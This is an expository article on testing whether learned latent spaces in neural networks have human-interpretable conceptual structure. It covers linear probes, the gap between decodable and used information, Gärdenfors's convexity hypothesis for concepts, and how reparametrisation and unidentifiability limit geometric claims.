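# Testing Whether Learned Latent Spaces Have Human-Interpretable Conceptual Structure

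## What would count as human-interpretable structure in a latent space?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of numerical steps called layers. Each intermediate layer represents the input as a vector, which is a list of numbers. A vector with k entries is a point in k-dimensional space, and the latent space of a trained network is the space of these vectors at a given layer. In most networks, no engineer decides what the individual numbers stand for; they result from training the network to do its task well. Researchers can then ask whether the arrangement of the points is related to how people sort the same inputs, such as whether photographs of dogs lie close together or whether pictures get steadily brighter along some line.

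Here, a concept is a category or graded property that a group of people can apply with fair agreement, such as "dog" or "bright". *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) notes that no stricter definition is generally accepted, then adopts five conditions from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. The definition used here keeps two of them, that concepts apply to things in the world and that they are public, so two people can have the same one. It leaves open whether concepts are also the parts that make up thoughts. Several of the tests are motivated by a more specific theory, Peter Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces, which treats a concept as a region of a geometric space.

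### Models with latent spaces

The simplest case is the autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder f maps an input x (for an image, its pixel values) to a much shorter vector z = f(x), the latent code. The decoder g maps the code back to an output the same size as x. Training minimises the average squared difference between x and g(f(x)), so the code has to hold the information needed for reconstruction in a few numbers. This objective doesn't constrain how the codes are arranged relative to one another. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, warn that the resulting space may have no useful geometry: similar inputs can get distant codes, and the codes can fall into isolated clusters with gaps between them, where the decoder produces nonsense.

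Kingma and Welling introduced a variant with more order in it, the variational autoencoder (VAE), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). For each input its encoder outputs a small cloud of possible codes, with a mean and a spread for every coordinate, instead of a single point. The model also has a prior, a probability distribution over latent vectors that the designer fixes in advance, usually a round Gaussian cloud centred on the origin. Training maximises

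E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is high when codes from the encoder's cloud q decode to something close to the input. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as q moves away from the prior p. This penalty pulls the clouds towards the centre and makes them overlap. Bandeira and colleagues describe the hope that neighbouring points will then decode to similar outputs. This is a reason to expect a smooth space, but a smooth space can still lack any line or axis that a person would care to name.

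In a generative adversarial network (GAN), as described in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014), a generator turns random vectors drawn from a prior into images, and a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a given image came from the real data. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), an overview of the method, stresses that the generator has no direct access to real images and learns only through the discriminator's signal. The latent space is the space of the generator's random input vectors. Researchers can decode any point in it, but a GAN has no encoder, so finding the point that corresponds to a given photograph takes extra work. *Generative Adversarial Nets* already shows handwritten digits decoded from a series of points along straight lines in this space. Decoding points while changing one coordinate or moving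 along one direction is called a latent traversal.

An embedding is the vector that a network assigns to an item, such as a word, sentence or picture, to represent it in later computations. Image classifiers and language models produce embeddings but have no decoder to turn a chosen point back into a picture or text, so researchers often have to work from the vectors alone.

### A running example and four geometric properties

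Suppose every image in a collection shows one square on a black background, and the images differ only in the square's size and brightness. Properties like these, which vary between data items and which the designer of a test dataset knows for each item, are called factors of variation. Size, s, and brightness, b, are each measured on a scale from −1 to 1, with the average at 0. An autoencoder encodes each image as two latent numbers, z₁ and z₂, so the whole latent space can be plotted in two dimensions.

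In the simplest case, z₁ = s and z₂ = b, so each axis carries one factor. Disentanglement metrics try to score this property. If training instead produces z₁ = s + b and z₂ = s − b, both axes mix the factors, but each factor still has its own direction, with size increasing steadily along one diagonal and brightness along the other. Much work on language models looks for directions of this kind. The idea behind it is the linear representation hypothesis, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes as the view that concepts form linear subspaces in a model's representations.

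People also test regions and distances. A region holds a concept's members if, for example, the large bright squares fill one corner of the sheet and no small or dim ones fall there. Distances track similarity if images that people judge alike lie close together. A space can have one of these properties without the others, so each needs its own test. With z₁ = 100s and z₂ = b, each axis carries exactly one factor and the large bright squares still have their corner, but distance depends almost entirely on size. A dim square and a bright one of equal size are therefore close together, however different they look to a person. *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics* (Zhang, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025), a survey of autoencoders for language, lists directions, distances and clusters as what a well-organised latent space should offer.

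The most common tool is the linear probe, a linear classifier or regression trained on frozen latent vectors to predict a label. To predict size, researchers fit the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant c so that w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + c is as close as possible to s. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, because they measure it without changing it.

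### Five claims that need separate evidence

The statement that a network "represents size" can mean any of these things, and papers often shift from one meaning to the next.

1. Present: the latent vectors contain information about size.
2. Simple form: that information has a simple geometric arrangement, such as a straight direction.
3. Shared concept: the property with the simple arrangement is one that people recognise and apply alike.
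4. Readable: a person can work out what the arrangement stands for without a label from someone who already has the answer.
5. Used: the network's later computations depend on it.

Information can be present in a latent space without having a simple form. Suppose we twist the tidy code (s, b) by rotating every point about the origin through an angle proportional to its distance from the origin, so that the outer points go round several times. The twist is reversible, so no information is lost, and a flexible enough readout could recover size exactly. A linear probe would find next to nothing, because no straight direction tracks size any more. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026), a paper on recognising the intent of drones, defines the distinction formally. A representation φ encodes a variable M if their mutual information I(φ; M), the amount of information each carries about the other,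 exceeds some threshold above zero. Encoding depends only on φ and M, and it is a very weak condition, since any non-trivial correlation meets it. Decodability also depends on the chosen family of readouts and on how much error one tolerates.

Real systems, including living ones, show the same gap. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that the signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but the brain has to process them much further before a linear readout could extract it. Alain and Bengio print a photograph of a lion beside its raw file contents in hexadecimal, which contain at least as much information, but a person can recognise the lion only in the photograph. They also note that, by the data processing inequality, no layer of a network can contain more information about the input than the layer before it. Yet in ResNet-50, an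 image classifier, the error of their linear probes fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the last layer they probed. The network had made the information easier to extract without adding any, so measuring only whether information is present would miss what the network had achieved. However, in an untrained network for handwritten digits, they found that random layers alone cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Some linear structure therefore comes from the architecture, and a good probe score is weak evidence of learning unless it is compared with the score from an untrained network.

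An axis can have a simple form without matching a concept that people share. In the mixed code, z₂ = s − b runs from small bright squares to large dim ones. The axis is straight, and a linear probe for "size minus brightness" would score 100%, but hardly anyone sorts squares that way. A probe cannot expose this problem, because the researcher supplies the label and so tests only properties that somebody has already thought of. The vectors alone cannot show whether an axis matches a concept either. An axis for the total light in the picture, roughly area times brightness, might look like an arbitrary mixture to most viewers and like an ordinary quantity to a photographer. Evidence that an axis matches a shared concept has to come from people, through labels they agree on or their judgments of similarity.

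The same mixed code shows that a shared concept can have a simple form and still be unreadable. Size lies along the diagonal, and a researcher with size labels will find it at once. Someone without labels would probably start by moving along each axis in turn. Along z₁ the square grows and brightens, and the observer might conclude that a lamp is coming closer. Along z₂ it grows and dims. In two dimensions the observer would probably try the diagonals before long, but a space of several hundred dimensions has far too many directions to try, so finding size there depends on the labels. For the same reason, if a row of images in a published figure obviously shows "size" to a reader who has seen the caption, that is poor evidence that the reader would have thought of the word without it.

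The last gap, between what a person can read and what the network uses, has attracted the most attention. Suppose a classifier attached to the tidy code sorts the squares into "bright" and "dim" from z₂ alone. Anyone can read size off z₁, but changing z₁ never changes the classifier's answer. The autoencoder's decoder does depend on z₁, since it draws a larger square when z₁ increases. A claim about use therefore has to name the output. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* formally defines a classifier as using M if setting M to one value rather than another changes the distribution of the classifier's outputs, so observing that M and the output are associated is not enough to show use.

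In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) deliberately built such a case. They trained sentence encoders to predict whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe on the simplest encoder still distinguished past from present with about 82% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, and did no better on an encoder trained on the same quantity of ordinary text. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors used as a starting point. With randomly initialised word vectors instead, accuracy for that encoder dropped from about 84% to about 60%, still above chance. These models are small by current standards, and the probe was a one-layer network instead of a linear one, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest. The design is still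 useful because it shows that if a property cannot help with the task and a probe finds it anyway, the probe's success is not evidence that the task relies on it.

The five claims do not form a ranking in which each is stronger than the last. For example, a decoder that learned to untwist the twisted code would depend completely on size, even though size had no simple form anywhere that a person could find. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions between what probes can decode and what affects the output in vision transformers trained to count objects. These networks process an image as a set of patches, with one vector for each. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the vectors of the object patches, but swapping those vectors for ones from another image no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, the swap flipped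 the answer, though probes recovered little about the count. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a parallel finding from neuroscience that the category of a seen object can be decoded across much of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person categorises it.

The results of interventions can be ambiguous. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role, because if changing a component alters the output, the component matters, but its contribution is still unknown. A weak effect is also hard to interpret, because later parts of a language model can partly compensate when researchers disable an earlier one. Some philosophers of science include use in their definition of representation. For part of a model to represent a concept, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human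 Concepts* (2023) requires that the part become active with instances of the concept and that removing or altering it disrupt the concept's function in the prediction. Neither condition concerns geometry, so the twisted code could meet both. Baker and colleagues distinguish carrying information, being useful for a goal, having a usable format and being in actual use. Their scheme has no counterpart to the shared and readable claims, because the user they have in mind is the system itself, and a format that suits the next layer very well can mean nothing to any human.

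### Why a simple geometry is worth looking for

Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour by what goes on inside it. A simple geometry would make the concepts in a latent space much easier to name, monitor and edit. If a straight direction stands for a concept, people can monitor it with a single weighted sum of the latent numbers and edit it by adding a vector. Zhang and colleagues count an edit as successful if the target attribute takes its new value with high probability while every other attribute shifts by no more than a small tolerance. In the tidy code, raising z₁ enlarges the square without changing its brightness. In the mixed code, the same edit needs equal steps along both axes, which is little extra work once someone has found the direction. In the twisted code, no fixed vector works for every square, because a step that enlarges one may shrink or dim another.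 The editor would have to recalculate the step at every point.

The jobs depend on different claims. Naming an axis that nobody has labelled requires that it be readable. Editing requires that the network use the direction, since otherwise the edit does nothing. Monitoring is riskier, because an accurate monitor can still mislead the person who relies on it. For example, a probe on z₁ in the bright-or-dim classifier would report the size of every square correctly, but its operator would learn nothing about why the classifier gave its answers.

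## What does the theory of conceptual spaces say a concept is?

Peter Gärdenfors, a cognitive scientist and philosopher at Lund University, proposed in 1990 that natural concepts occupy convex regions of a space whose dimensions are perceivable qualities. He extended the idea in two books, *Conceptual Spaces* (2000) and *The Geometry of Meaning* (2014). A convex region contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points, so a disc is convex but a ring or a crescent is not. The theory gives anyone testing whether the points for "dog" form a tidy region a reason to expect that region to be convex.

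The proposal began as an answer to a puzzle about how people generalise from past cases. The philosopher Nelson Goodman coined "grue" for things that are green if observed before some future date and blue if observed after it. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, yet nobody expects emeralds to look blue after the date, and logic alone gives no reason to prefer one word over the other. Gärdenfors offered a geometric reason to prefer "green". Suppose colour runs along one axis from green at 0 to blue at 1, and time of observation runs along another. A green thing seen five years before the date is grue, and so is a blue thing seen one year after it. On the segment between them, the point one year before the date is two-thirds of the way to blue, and a mostly blue thing seen that early is not grue. Grue is therefore not convex, because a point between two grue things can fall outside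 it, while green is convex. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap excluded grue more simply, by barring descriptions that depend on an absolute date. Gärdenfors preferred convexity because it also excludes "red or green", which doesn't mention a date.

### Dimensions, domains and regions

A quality dimension is a way in which things can seem alike or different, such as temperature, pitch or hue. Each dimension has its own structure. Hue forms a circle, and Gärdenfors describes weight as a half-line starting at zero, because science has no negative weights.

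Two dimensions are integral if a person cannot give something a value on one without also giving it a value on the other, and separable otherwise. Pitch and loudness are integral, for example, because any tone with a pitch also has a loudness. A domain is a set of integral dimensions that are separable from all other dimensions. Hue, saturation and brightness make up the colour domain.

The distinction affects how the theory measures distance. Within a domain it uses ordinary Euclidean distance. Across domains it adds the separate distances together, which gives the city-block or Manhattan metric, named after the way one walks around a grid of streets. Bechberger and Kühnberger (2017), in *A Thorough Formalization of Conceptual Spaces*, write the whole distance as

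d(x, y) = Σ_δ w_δ √( Σ_{i in δ} w_i (x_i − y_i)² ),

where δ runs over the domains, i runs over the dimensions inside each one, and the weights w express how much each matters in the current context. The squares from the previous section vary in size and brightness, which belong to different domains. With equal weights of 1, two squares that differ by 0.6 in size and 0.8 in brightness are 1.4 apart by the city-block sum, against 1.0 by the Euclidean formula. Bechberger and Kühnberger cite psychological experiments in which the sum matched people's similarity ratings better for stimuli of just this kind. (The psychologist Amos Tversky doubted that similarity behaves like a distance at all.)

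The theory defines a natural property, such as "red", as a convex region of one domain. A natural concept, such as "apple", is a set of regions in several domains, with weights for how much each domain matters and information about how the regions are correlated. Gärdenfors has stated the convexity requirement in different ways. In 2000 he required convexity only of properties, while later versions require it of each region that contributes to a concept. He has also said more broadly that a natural concept is a convex region of a conceptual space. An objection to one version may therefore not apply to another.

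### From prototypes to convex cells

The best-known argument for convexity starts from prototype theory, which the psychologist Eleanor Rosch developed in the 1970s. People judge some members of a category to be more representative than others. For example, they consider an orange a better example of a fruit than a durian. The argument assumes that each concept has a prototype, which is a point in the space, and that people assign a thing to the concept whose prototype is nearest in Euclidean distance. If these assumptions hold, every concept occupies a convex region.

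The proof for two prototypes p and q is short. A point x belongs with p when |x − p|² ≤ |x − q|². Multiplying out and cancelling |x|² leaves

2(q − p)·x ≤ |q|² − |p|².

The left side is a weighted sum of the coordinates of x and the right side is a constant, so the points that satisfy the inequality form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. If two points satisfy it, so does every point on the segment between them, because its weighted sum lies between theirs. With more than two prototypes, the region for p is the overlap of the half-spaces from comparing p with each rival, and an overlap of convex regions is convex. Mathematicians call this division of the space into cells a Voronoi tessellation.

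Suppose one prototype is the smallest, dimmest square, at (−1, −1), and the other is the largest square of average brightness, at (1, 0). With Euclidean distance, the boundary between their categories is the line 2s + b = −0.5, where s is size and b is brightness. But size and brightness are separable, so the theory requires city-block distance, which adds the differences in size and brightness. The proof that categories are convex then fails. A small, very bright square at (−0.6, 1) is 2.4 from the small dim prototype and 2.6 from the large one. A fairly large, very dim square at (0.4, −1) is 1.4 from the small dim prototype and 1.6 from the large one, so both squares belong with the small dim prototype. The square halfway between them, at (−0.1, 0), is 1.9 from that prototype and 1.1 from the other, so it falls in the other category.

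Much of the philosopher José Hernández-Conde's argument against the theory, in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, depends on this sensitivity to the metric. He adds that even integral dimensions may not be quite Euclidean. The city-block and Euclidean metrics belong to one family, with exponents 1 and 2. In a 1972 experiment by Handel and Imai, an exponent of 1.7 best fitted integral dimensions. Hernández-Conde plots the cells for that exponent, and they are not convex.

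Hernández-Conde also describes how a concept's region can fail to be convex even when the metric is Euclidean. Someone who has seen hundreds of dogs and four foxes might be readier to call an ambiguous animal a dog. He models this by multiplying the distance to each prototype by 1 + 1/n, where n is the number of examples seen of that category, so distances to "fox" grow by a quarter and distances to "dog" hardly change. In two dimensions, the boundary becomes a circle around the fox prototype, and the dog region, which is everything outside the circle, is not convex. He offers this as a possibility and presents no data showing that people categorise this way.

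What the nearest-prototype rule guarantees under all these unweighted metrics is a star-shaped region, one with a central point from which straight lines to every other point stay inside. Let O be an object that belongs with prototype P, let A lie on the segment from O to P, and let Q be any rival prototype. Then

d(A, P) = d(O, P) − d(O, A) ≤ d(O, Q) − d(O, A) ≤ d(A, Q).

The middle step holds because O is at least as close to P as to Q, and the last follows from the triangle inequality. So A belongs with P too. Hernández-Conde concludes that prototype effects don't justify requiring more than star-shapedness.

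Gärdenfors (2019), in *Convexity Is an Empirical Law in the Theory of Conceptual Spaces*, answers that he never offered convexity as a necessary truth. An earlier version of the reply, *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces*, accepts that prototypes alone lead only to star-shaped regions and proposes convexity as a stronger hypothesis that experiments could refute. It also points out that "long" and "heavy" have no prototypes but still cover unbroken ranges. This is a fair defence of the hypothesis, but it weakens the best-known argument for it, because wherever distance is not Euclidean, convex concepts would need an explanation other than the nearest-prototype rule.

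### Learning from few examples and agreeing on words

Two further arguments for convexity concern learning and memory. First, someone who knows that a concept is convex and has seen two members can infer that everything between them belongs too. Second, a learner who takes the average of each category's examples as its prototype can classify everything else by remembering only that one point per category. Hernández-Conde objects that this reduction in memory comes from storing prototypes and holds whatever shape the regions have. He is right about memory, but the inference from two members to the cases between them does need convexity.

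A learner also has to decide how far to generalise from a single example. The psychologist Roger Shepard proposed in 1987 that the tendency to treat a new stimulus like a familiar one falls off exponentially with the psychological distance between them. Gärdenfors uses the same form for similarity, Sim(x, y) = e^(−c·d(x, y)), where c is a positive constant. A one-dimensional case shows where the exponential can come from. Suppose an animal finds a berry good to eat and assumes that edible berries fill an interval of sizes, of unknown length and position, that includes this one. If the interval has length s, a berry whose size differs from the first by x also falls inside it with probability 1 − x/s, or zero if x is greater than s. The animal then averages this probability over the possible lengths. If the lengths have probability density (4/μ²)·s·e^(−2s/μ), where μ is the mean length, the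 average is exactly e^(−2x/μ).

This derivation already assumes an interval, a region without gaps. Shepard thought evolution would have favoured regions without odd shapes, and according to Hernández-Conde, this was Gärdenfors's main reason in 2000 for defining properties as convex regions. So the exponential law fits the theory well but is not independent evidence for convexity.

The remaining argument is about communication. The linguist Gerhard Jäger modelled a game in which a speaker sees a colour and has only a few words for it, and a hearer guesses the colour from the word. Both score higher the closer the guess is to the colour. The speaker does best by choosing the word whose usual interpretation is nearest to the colour she sees, and over many rounds the words come to divide the colour space into Voronoi cells. Hernández-Conde replies that Jäger assumed Euclidean distance, which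 guarantees that the cells are convex.

Gärdenfors (2024), in *Applications of Convexity in Semantics for Natural Language*, relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which any continuous mapping of a closed, bounded convex region into itself leaves at least one point where it was. If the mapping from a speaker's meanings to a hearer's and back is continuous, at least one meaning comes back unchanged. The theorem doesn't show that two people will find that meaning, or that they will agree about the rest of the region.

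### Evidence from colour words

The best evidence for convexity comes from colour. The World Color Survey, which set out to test whether universal constraints govern colour naming, collected colour names from an average of 24 speakers of each of 110 unwritten languages, or roughly 2,600 people (Kay and Cook, *World Color Survey*). Jäger (2009), in *Natural color categories are convex sets*, simplified these data using principal component analysis, a method that finds the few patterns accounting for most of the variation. He then tested the simplified categories for convexity in CIELab, a three-dimensional colour space designed so that distance roughly matches perceived difference. He concluded that the data support convexity in all the languages surveyed.

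The sample is broad enough that a quirk of English or of industrial societies is an unlikely explanation. However, the simplification before the test removes individual noise and could also smooth away real irregularities, so the finding describes the shared pattern in each language more than how any one speaker uses a word.

An experiment on how naming systems change provides similar evidence. Xu, Dowman and Griffiths taught people names for some colours, had them name the others, and used their answers to teach the next group, for thirteen rounds (*Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*, 2013). The naming systems became more like those found in real languages. Gärdenfors reads their published charts as showing clear signs of convexity after four rounds, but the experimenters did not test for it.

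Even for colour, whether a region is convex depends on how "between" is defined. Two opposite hues on the colour circle have equally short routes in both directions, so it is unclear which hues lie between them. The philosopher Thomas Mormann argued early on that for many colour spaces convexity is "an ill-defined and unstable concept". Gärdenfors now says that colour words need polar convexity, which defines the path between two colours by changes in hue angle and distance from the centre. Under this definition, the path between two equally vivid colours is an arc that stays equally vivid, whereas a straight line between them passes through duller shades. Jäger's result is for CIELab, and a region that is convex under one definition may not be convex under the other.

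Evidence is much scarcer outside colour. Igor Douven (2016) built a space of vessel shapes and asked people which ones were bowls and which were vases. For each label, he checked whether the smallest convex region containing every shape people gave that label also contained any shapes they did not. Individual answers passed this test with few exceptions, and the majority verdicts passed completely. Dautriche and Chemla (2016) found that when the examples of a new word leave a gap, people tend to infer that the word has two unrelated meanings. That finding fits convexity, but it would fit equally well if people only expected a concept to be in one piece.

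### Apples, swans and tall children

Hernández-Conde also proposes ordinary concepts as counterexamples to the convexity rule. Apples can be red or green but not orange, which lies between those colours, so the colours of apples don't form a convex region. Swans are black or white, with nothing in between. An apple has a dent at the top, so its outline isn't convex either.

Gärdenfors points out that the last example rests on a misunderstanding. The theory requires the set of apple shapes to be convex within the space of possible shapes, so that any shape between two apple shapes is also an apple shape. This can be true even if an apple's outline is dented. He admits, though, that the prediction cannot be tested directly until someone specifies the shape space. He answers the swan example by arguing that colour does not determine what a swan is. If explorers found a yellow bird that was otherwise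 like a swan, they would call it a swan, as Europeans did with the black ones in Australia. This is plausible for swans, but if a defender can dismiss a domain as irrelevant after convexity has failed in it, the hypothesis becomes hard to refute. For a fair test, researchers would have to specify beforehand which domains matter to the concept.

Bechberger and Kühnberger raise a problem with combining domains using the city-block metric. Under this metric, a point lies between two others if each of its coordinates lies between theirs. The points between two corners therefore fill a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, and the only convex regions are such boxes. A box cannot represent the fact that children's height rises with age. If the region for "child" includes a two-year-old of 0.85 metres and a thirteen-year-old of 1.60 metres, it must also include a two-year-old of 1.60 metres.

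Bechberger and Kühnberger (2018), in *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations*, suggest representing a concept as several boxes that all overlap in a central area. Their union is star-shaped, the central area serves as the prototype, and the boxes can be arranged in steps to follow how height increases with age. Membership is full inside the boxes and falls off exponentially outside them. They considered using Euclidean distance everywhere, which would allow slanted regions, but rejected it because it fits the similarity ratings less well and makes the division into domains almost pointless. They know of no psychological data showing that people's concepts are star-shaped, and offer the idea as a tool for artificial intelligence.

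A two-year-old 1.60 metres tall would be astonishing but would still be a child, so the example is less of a problem for convexity than it seems. The box may correctly define what counts as a child without describing what children are usually like, and a theory of concepts arguably needs to do both. Gärdenfors's definition lists correlations separately from the regions, so it can include this information but cannot express it geometrically.

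### What makes a region a natural concept

Convexity is only a necessary condition. "Not black" covers a region about as convex as the one for "red", but it tells a listener very little. In *What are natural concepts?* (2020), Douven and Gärdenfors therefore judge a whole system of concepts by how well it is designed. A good system puts little load on memory, is informative and can be learned from few examples, and its prototypes represent their categories well and are easy to tell apart. Douven and Gärdenfors sum up much of this as well-formedness, meaning that things under the same concept should be as similar as possible and things under different concepts as different as possible. Regier, Kay and Khetarpal had already given a formula for this in their 2007 work on colour naming. It adds sim(x, y) for every pair in the same category and 1 − sim(x, y) for every pair in different categories,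 where similarity runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose four equally bright squares have sizes −1, −0.8, 0.8 and 1, and the similarity of any two is 1 minus half their difference in size. A division's score is the total similarity of pairs in the same group plus the total dissimilarity (1 minus similarity) of pairs in different groups. Separating the two small squares from the two large ones scores 5.4, while separating the smallest square from the other three scores 3.2. Both divisions consist of unbroken ranges, so convexity alone does not favor either, but most people would surely make the first.

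Well-formedness as defined here depends only on distances within the space. Some philosophers think naturalness also depends on where real things fall in it. Dogs share a shape, a range of sounds and a way of behaving, and few animals mix these features with a cat's. A concept that picks out such a dense cluster lets people infer from an animal's shape that it barks. The distribution of real things matters because the evidence for convexity comes mostly from single domains such as colour, while most nouns draw on several domains, and children learn many of those nouns before colour words.

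### What the theory predicts for other learners

These arguments also apply to systems other than brains. If a system places things in a space where distance tracks perceived similarity, and sorts them by similarity to the examples it has learned, then anything between two members of a concept should usually be a member too. The system should also respond less strongly to new cases the farther they are from familiar ones, and it should need few examples to learn a new concept. Of these three predictions, the first is the one researchers have since tried to measure in trained networks.

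The condition about distance matters because Gärdenfors's dimensions are qualities that people perceive, and the coordinates of a latent space need not be. In the twisted code of the previous section, the large squares lie along a spiral, so they would fail any convexity test based on straight segments, even though the code contains their sizes exactly. This failure would count against the arrangement of the space, but it would not show that the system lacked the concept.

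The theory also doesn't imply that every convex region is a concept. Squares with a size between 0.13 and 0.31 and a brightness between −0.42 and −0.40 fill a convex box, but probably no language has a word for them. Cutting the whole space into cells with randomly placed straight lines would also make every cell convex. The theory predicts that the points for a concept people already have, such as "dog", will fill a convex region, but a convex region found without a label might not correspond to anything people would recognise.

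## Does the geometry belong to the model or to the choice of coordinates?

Any test of this prediction on a trained network meets a difficulty at the start: the network's inputs and outputs do not determine how its latent points are arranged. Take an autoencoder with encoder f and decoder g, and let T be any invertible map of the latent space. Replace the encoder with one that computes the old code and then applies T, and the decoder with one that reverses T first. For every input x,

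g(T⁻¹(T(f(x)))) = g(f(x)),

so the outputs are exactly the same, although the codes now lie wherever T puts them. Such a change is a reparametrisation. The tidy, mixed and twisted codes for the squares are reparametrisations of one another, and anyone who has a decoder for one of them can build a decoder for the others.

The same holds for a classifier. If the next layer multiplies the latent vector h by a weight matrix W, then replacing h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹ changes nothing downstream, for any invertible matrix D. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, made this replacement in trained image classifiers. In a small network for handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity of two latent vectors (the cosine of the angle between them) changed by 0.13 on average. Images kept roughly eight of their ten nearest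 neighbours on average (a mean overlap of 0.72, measured as shared members divided by all distinct members). In a small network for photographs, Cain used a matrix that stretched one direction 20 times as much as another, and about 37% of the images got a new nearest neighbour.

### Which properties survive which changes

Suppose that size s and brightness b are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, instead of staying between −1 and 1. Rotating the tidy code by 45 degrees gives

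z₁ = (s − b)/√2, z₂ = (s + b)/√2,

which are the axes of the mixed code apart from order and scale. The original cloud of points is round, so the rotated cloud has the same distribution. All Euclidean distances stay the same, convex regions stay convex, and a refitted linear probe predicts size as well as before. But z₂ now has a correlation of 0.71 with both factors, and z₁ has a correlation of 0.71 with size and −0.71 with brightness. Someone who checked only distances, regions and probe scores would notice no difference, although neither axis carries a single factor any more.

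The rotation also changes city-block distances, which the theory of conceptual spaces uses across domains. The squares at (0, 0) and (1, 1) are 2 apart before the rotation and 1.41 apart after it, because the second square moves to (0, 1.41). A researcher therefore has to know which directions in a latent space are the quality dimensions to apply the theory to it.

Stretching an axis keeps one factor on each axis, as in the code with z₁ = 100s, and keeps convex regions convex, but it can reverse the order of distances. For example, the slightly larger square at (1, 0) is nearer to the average square at the origin than the much brighter one at (0, 2) is. Multiplying the first coordinate by 10 changes their distances from 1 and 2 to 10 and 2, so the brighter square becomes the nearer one.

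Every invertible affine map preserves convexity. Such a map has the form F(x) = Ax + c, where A is an invertible matrix and c is a fixed vector. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* proves this in a few lines.

 Let C be a convex region and take two points F(x) and F(y) in its image. Any point on the segment between them has the form

λF(x) + (1 − λ)F(y) = A(λx + (1 − λ)y) + c = F(λx + (1 − λ)y)

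for some λ between 0 and 1. Since C is convex, it contains λx + (1 − λ)y, so the image contains the point. A related score, graph convexity, replaces straight segments with shortest paths through a graph that joins each point to its nearest neighbours. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* proves that this score survives rotation and uniform scaling. Stretching a single axis can change it, because points can get new neighbours.

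Rescaling one axis nonlinearly can make a convex region non-convex. Let x be a square's size and y its brightness. The squares whose brightness is at least as great as their size fill the half-plane y ≥ x, which is convex. Cubing the size coordinate is invertible and preserves the order of sizes, but it changes the region to y ≥ ∛x. This region contains (0, 0) and (8, 2) but not their midpoint (4, 1), because 1 is less than the cube root of 4, which is about 1.59.

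In the table, "yes" means that a property always survives the change, and "no" means that it can fail to.

| Property | Rotation | Rescaling one axis | Warping one axis | Arbitrary invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information about a factor | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| One factor per axis | no | yes | yes | no |
| Accuracy of a refitted linear probe | yes | yes | no | no |
| Convexity of a region | yes | yes | no | no |
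| Graph convexity | yes | no | no | no |
| Order of Euclidean distances | yes | no | no | no |
| Cosine similarity | yes | no | no | no |
| City-block distances | no | no | no | no |

The entry for linear probes assumes that the probe is fitted without a penalty on large weights. With such a penalty, shrinking an axis can lower accuracy, because the probe needs larger weights to use the information on that axis.

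*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) warns that a score gives systematically wrong results when the changes that leave it unaffected differ from those the claim allows. For example, a linear probe explains 100% of the variance whether it is given the tidy code or the rotated version, so this score cannot support a claim that each axis carries one factor.

### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the axes

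With size and brightness labels, anyone can distinguish the tidy code from the rotated one by computing correlations. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that without labels or further assumptions no learner can, and that this is not peculiar to normal distributions. Their theorem concerns two or more independent factors z = (z₁, …, z_d) with a probability density. It states that infinitely many invertible maps m have both of these properties:

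- m(z) has exactly the same distribution as z;
- every coordinate of m(z) depends on every coordinate of z (formally, ∂mᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for all i and j).

Suppose a process G turns the factors z into images, x = G(z). The mixed factors m(z) give the same images through a process that first reverses m and then applies G. Since z and m(z) have the same distribution, both processes produce the same images with the same frequencies, and even unlimited data cannot distinguish them. If a learner finds a code with one coordinate of z on each axis, that code is entangled with respect to m(z).

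The construction has four steps:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile by the value that has this percentile in a standard normal distribution. The cloud of points is now round.
3. Rotate the cloud with a matrix that has no zero entries, so that every new coordinate mixes all the old ones.
4. Reverse the second step and then the first, which restores the original distribution.

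For instance, let size and brightness be uniform between −1 and 1 again, and take a square of size 0.5 and average brightness 0. Its percentiles are 0.75 and 0.5, and the matching normal values are 0.67 and 0. A 45-degree rotation turns these into 0.48 and 0.48, each at percentile 0.68, and mapping back gives (0.37, 0.37). The average square stays at (0, 0), so changing size alone changes both new coordinates. This map leaves the distribution uniform, whereas rotating the original values directly would tilt the square region they fill and reveal the rotation.

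The result builds on earlier work in independent component analysis, which tries to recover independent sources from mixtures of them, such as single voices from recordings of a crowd. This is possible for linear mixtures of non-Gaussian sources, but Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that the data do not in general identify the sources when the mixtures are nonlinear. Locatello and colleagues added an explicit construction in which the alternative factors are completely entangled with the original ones.

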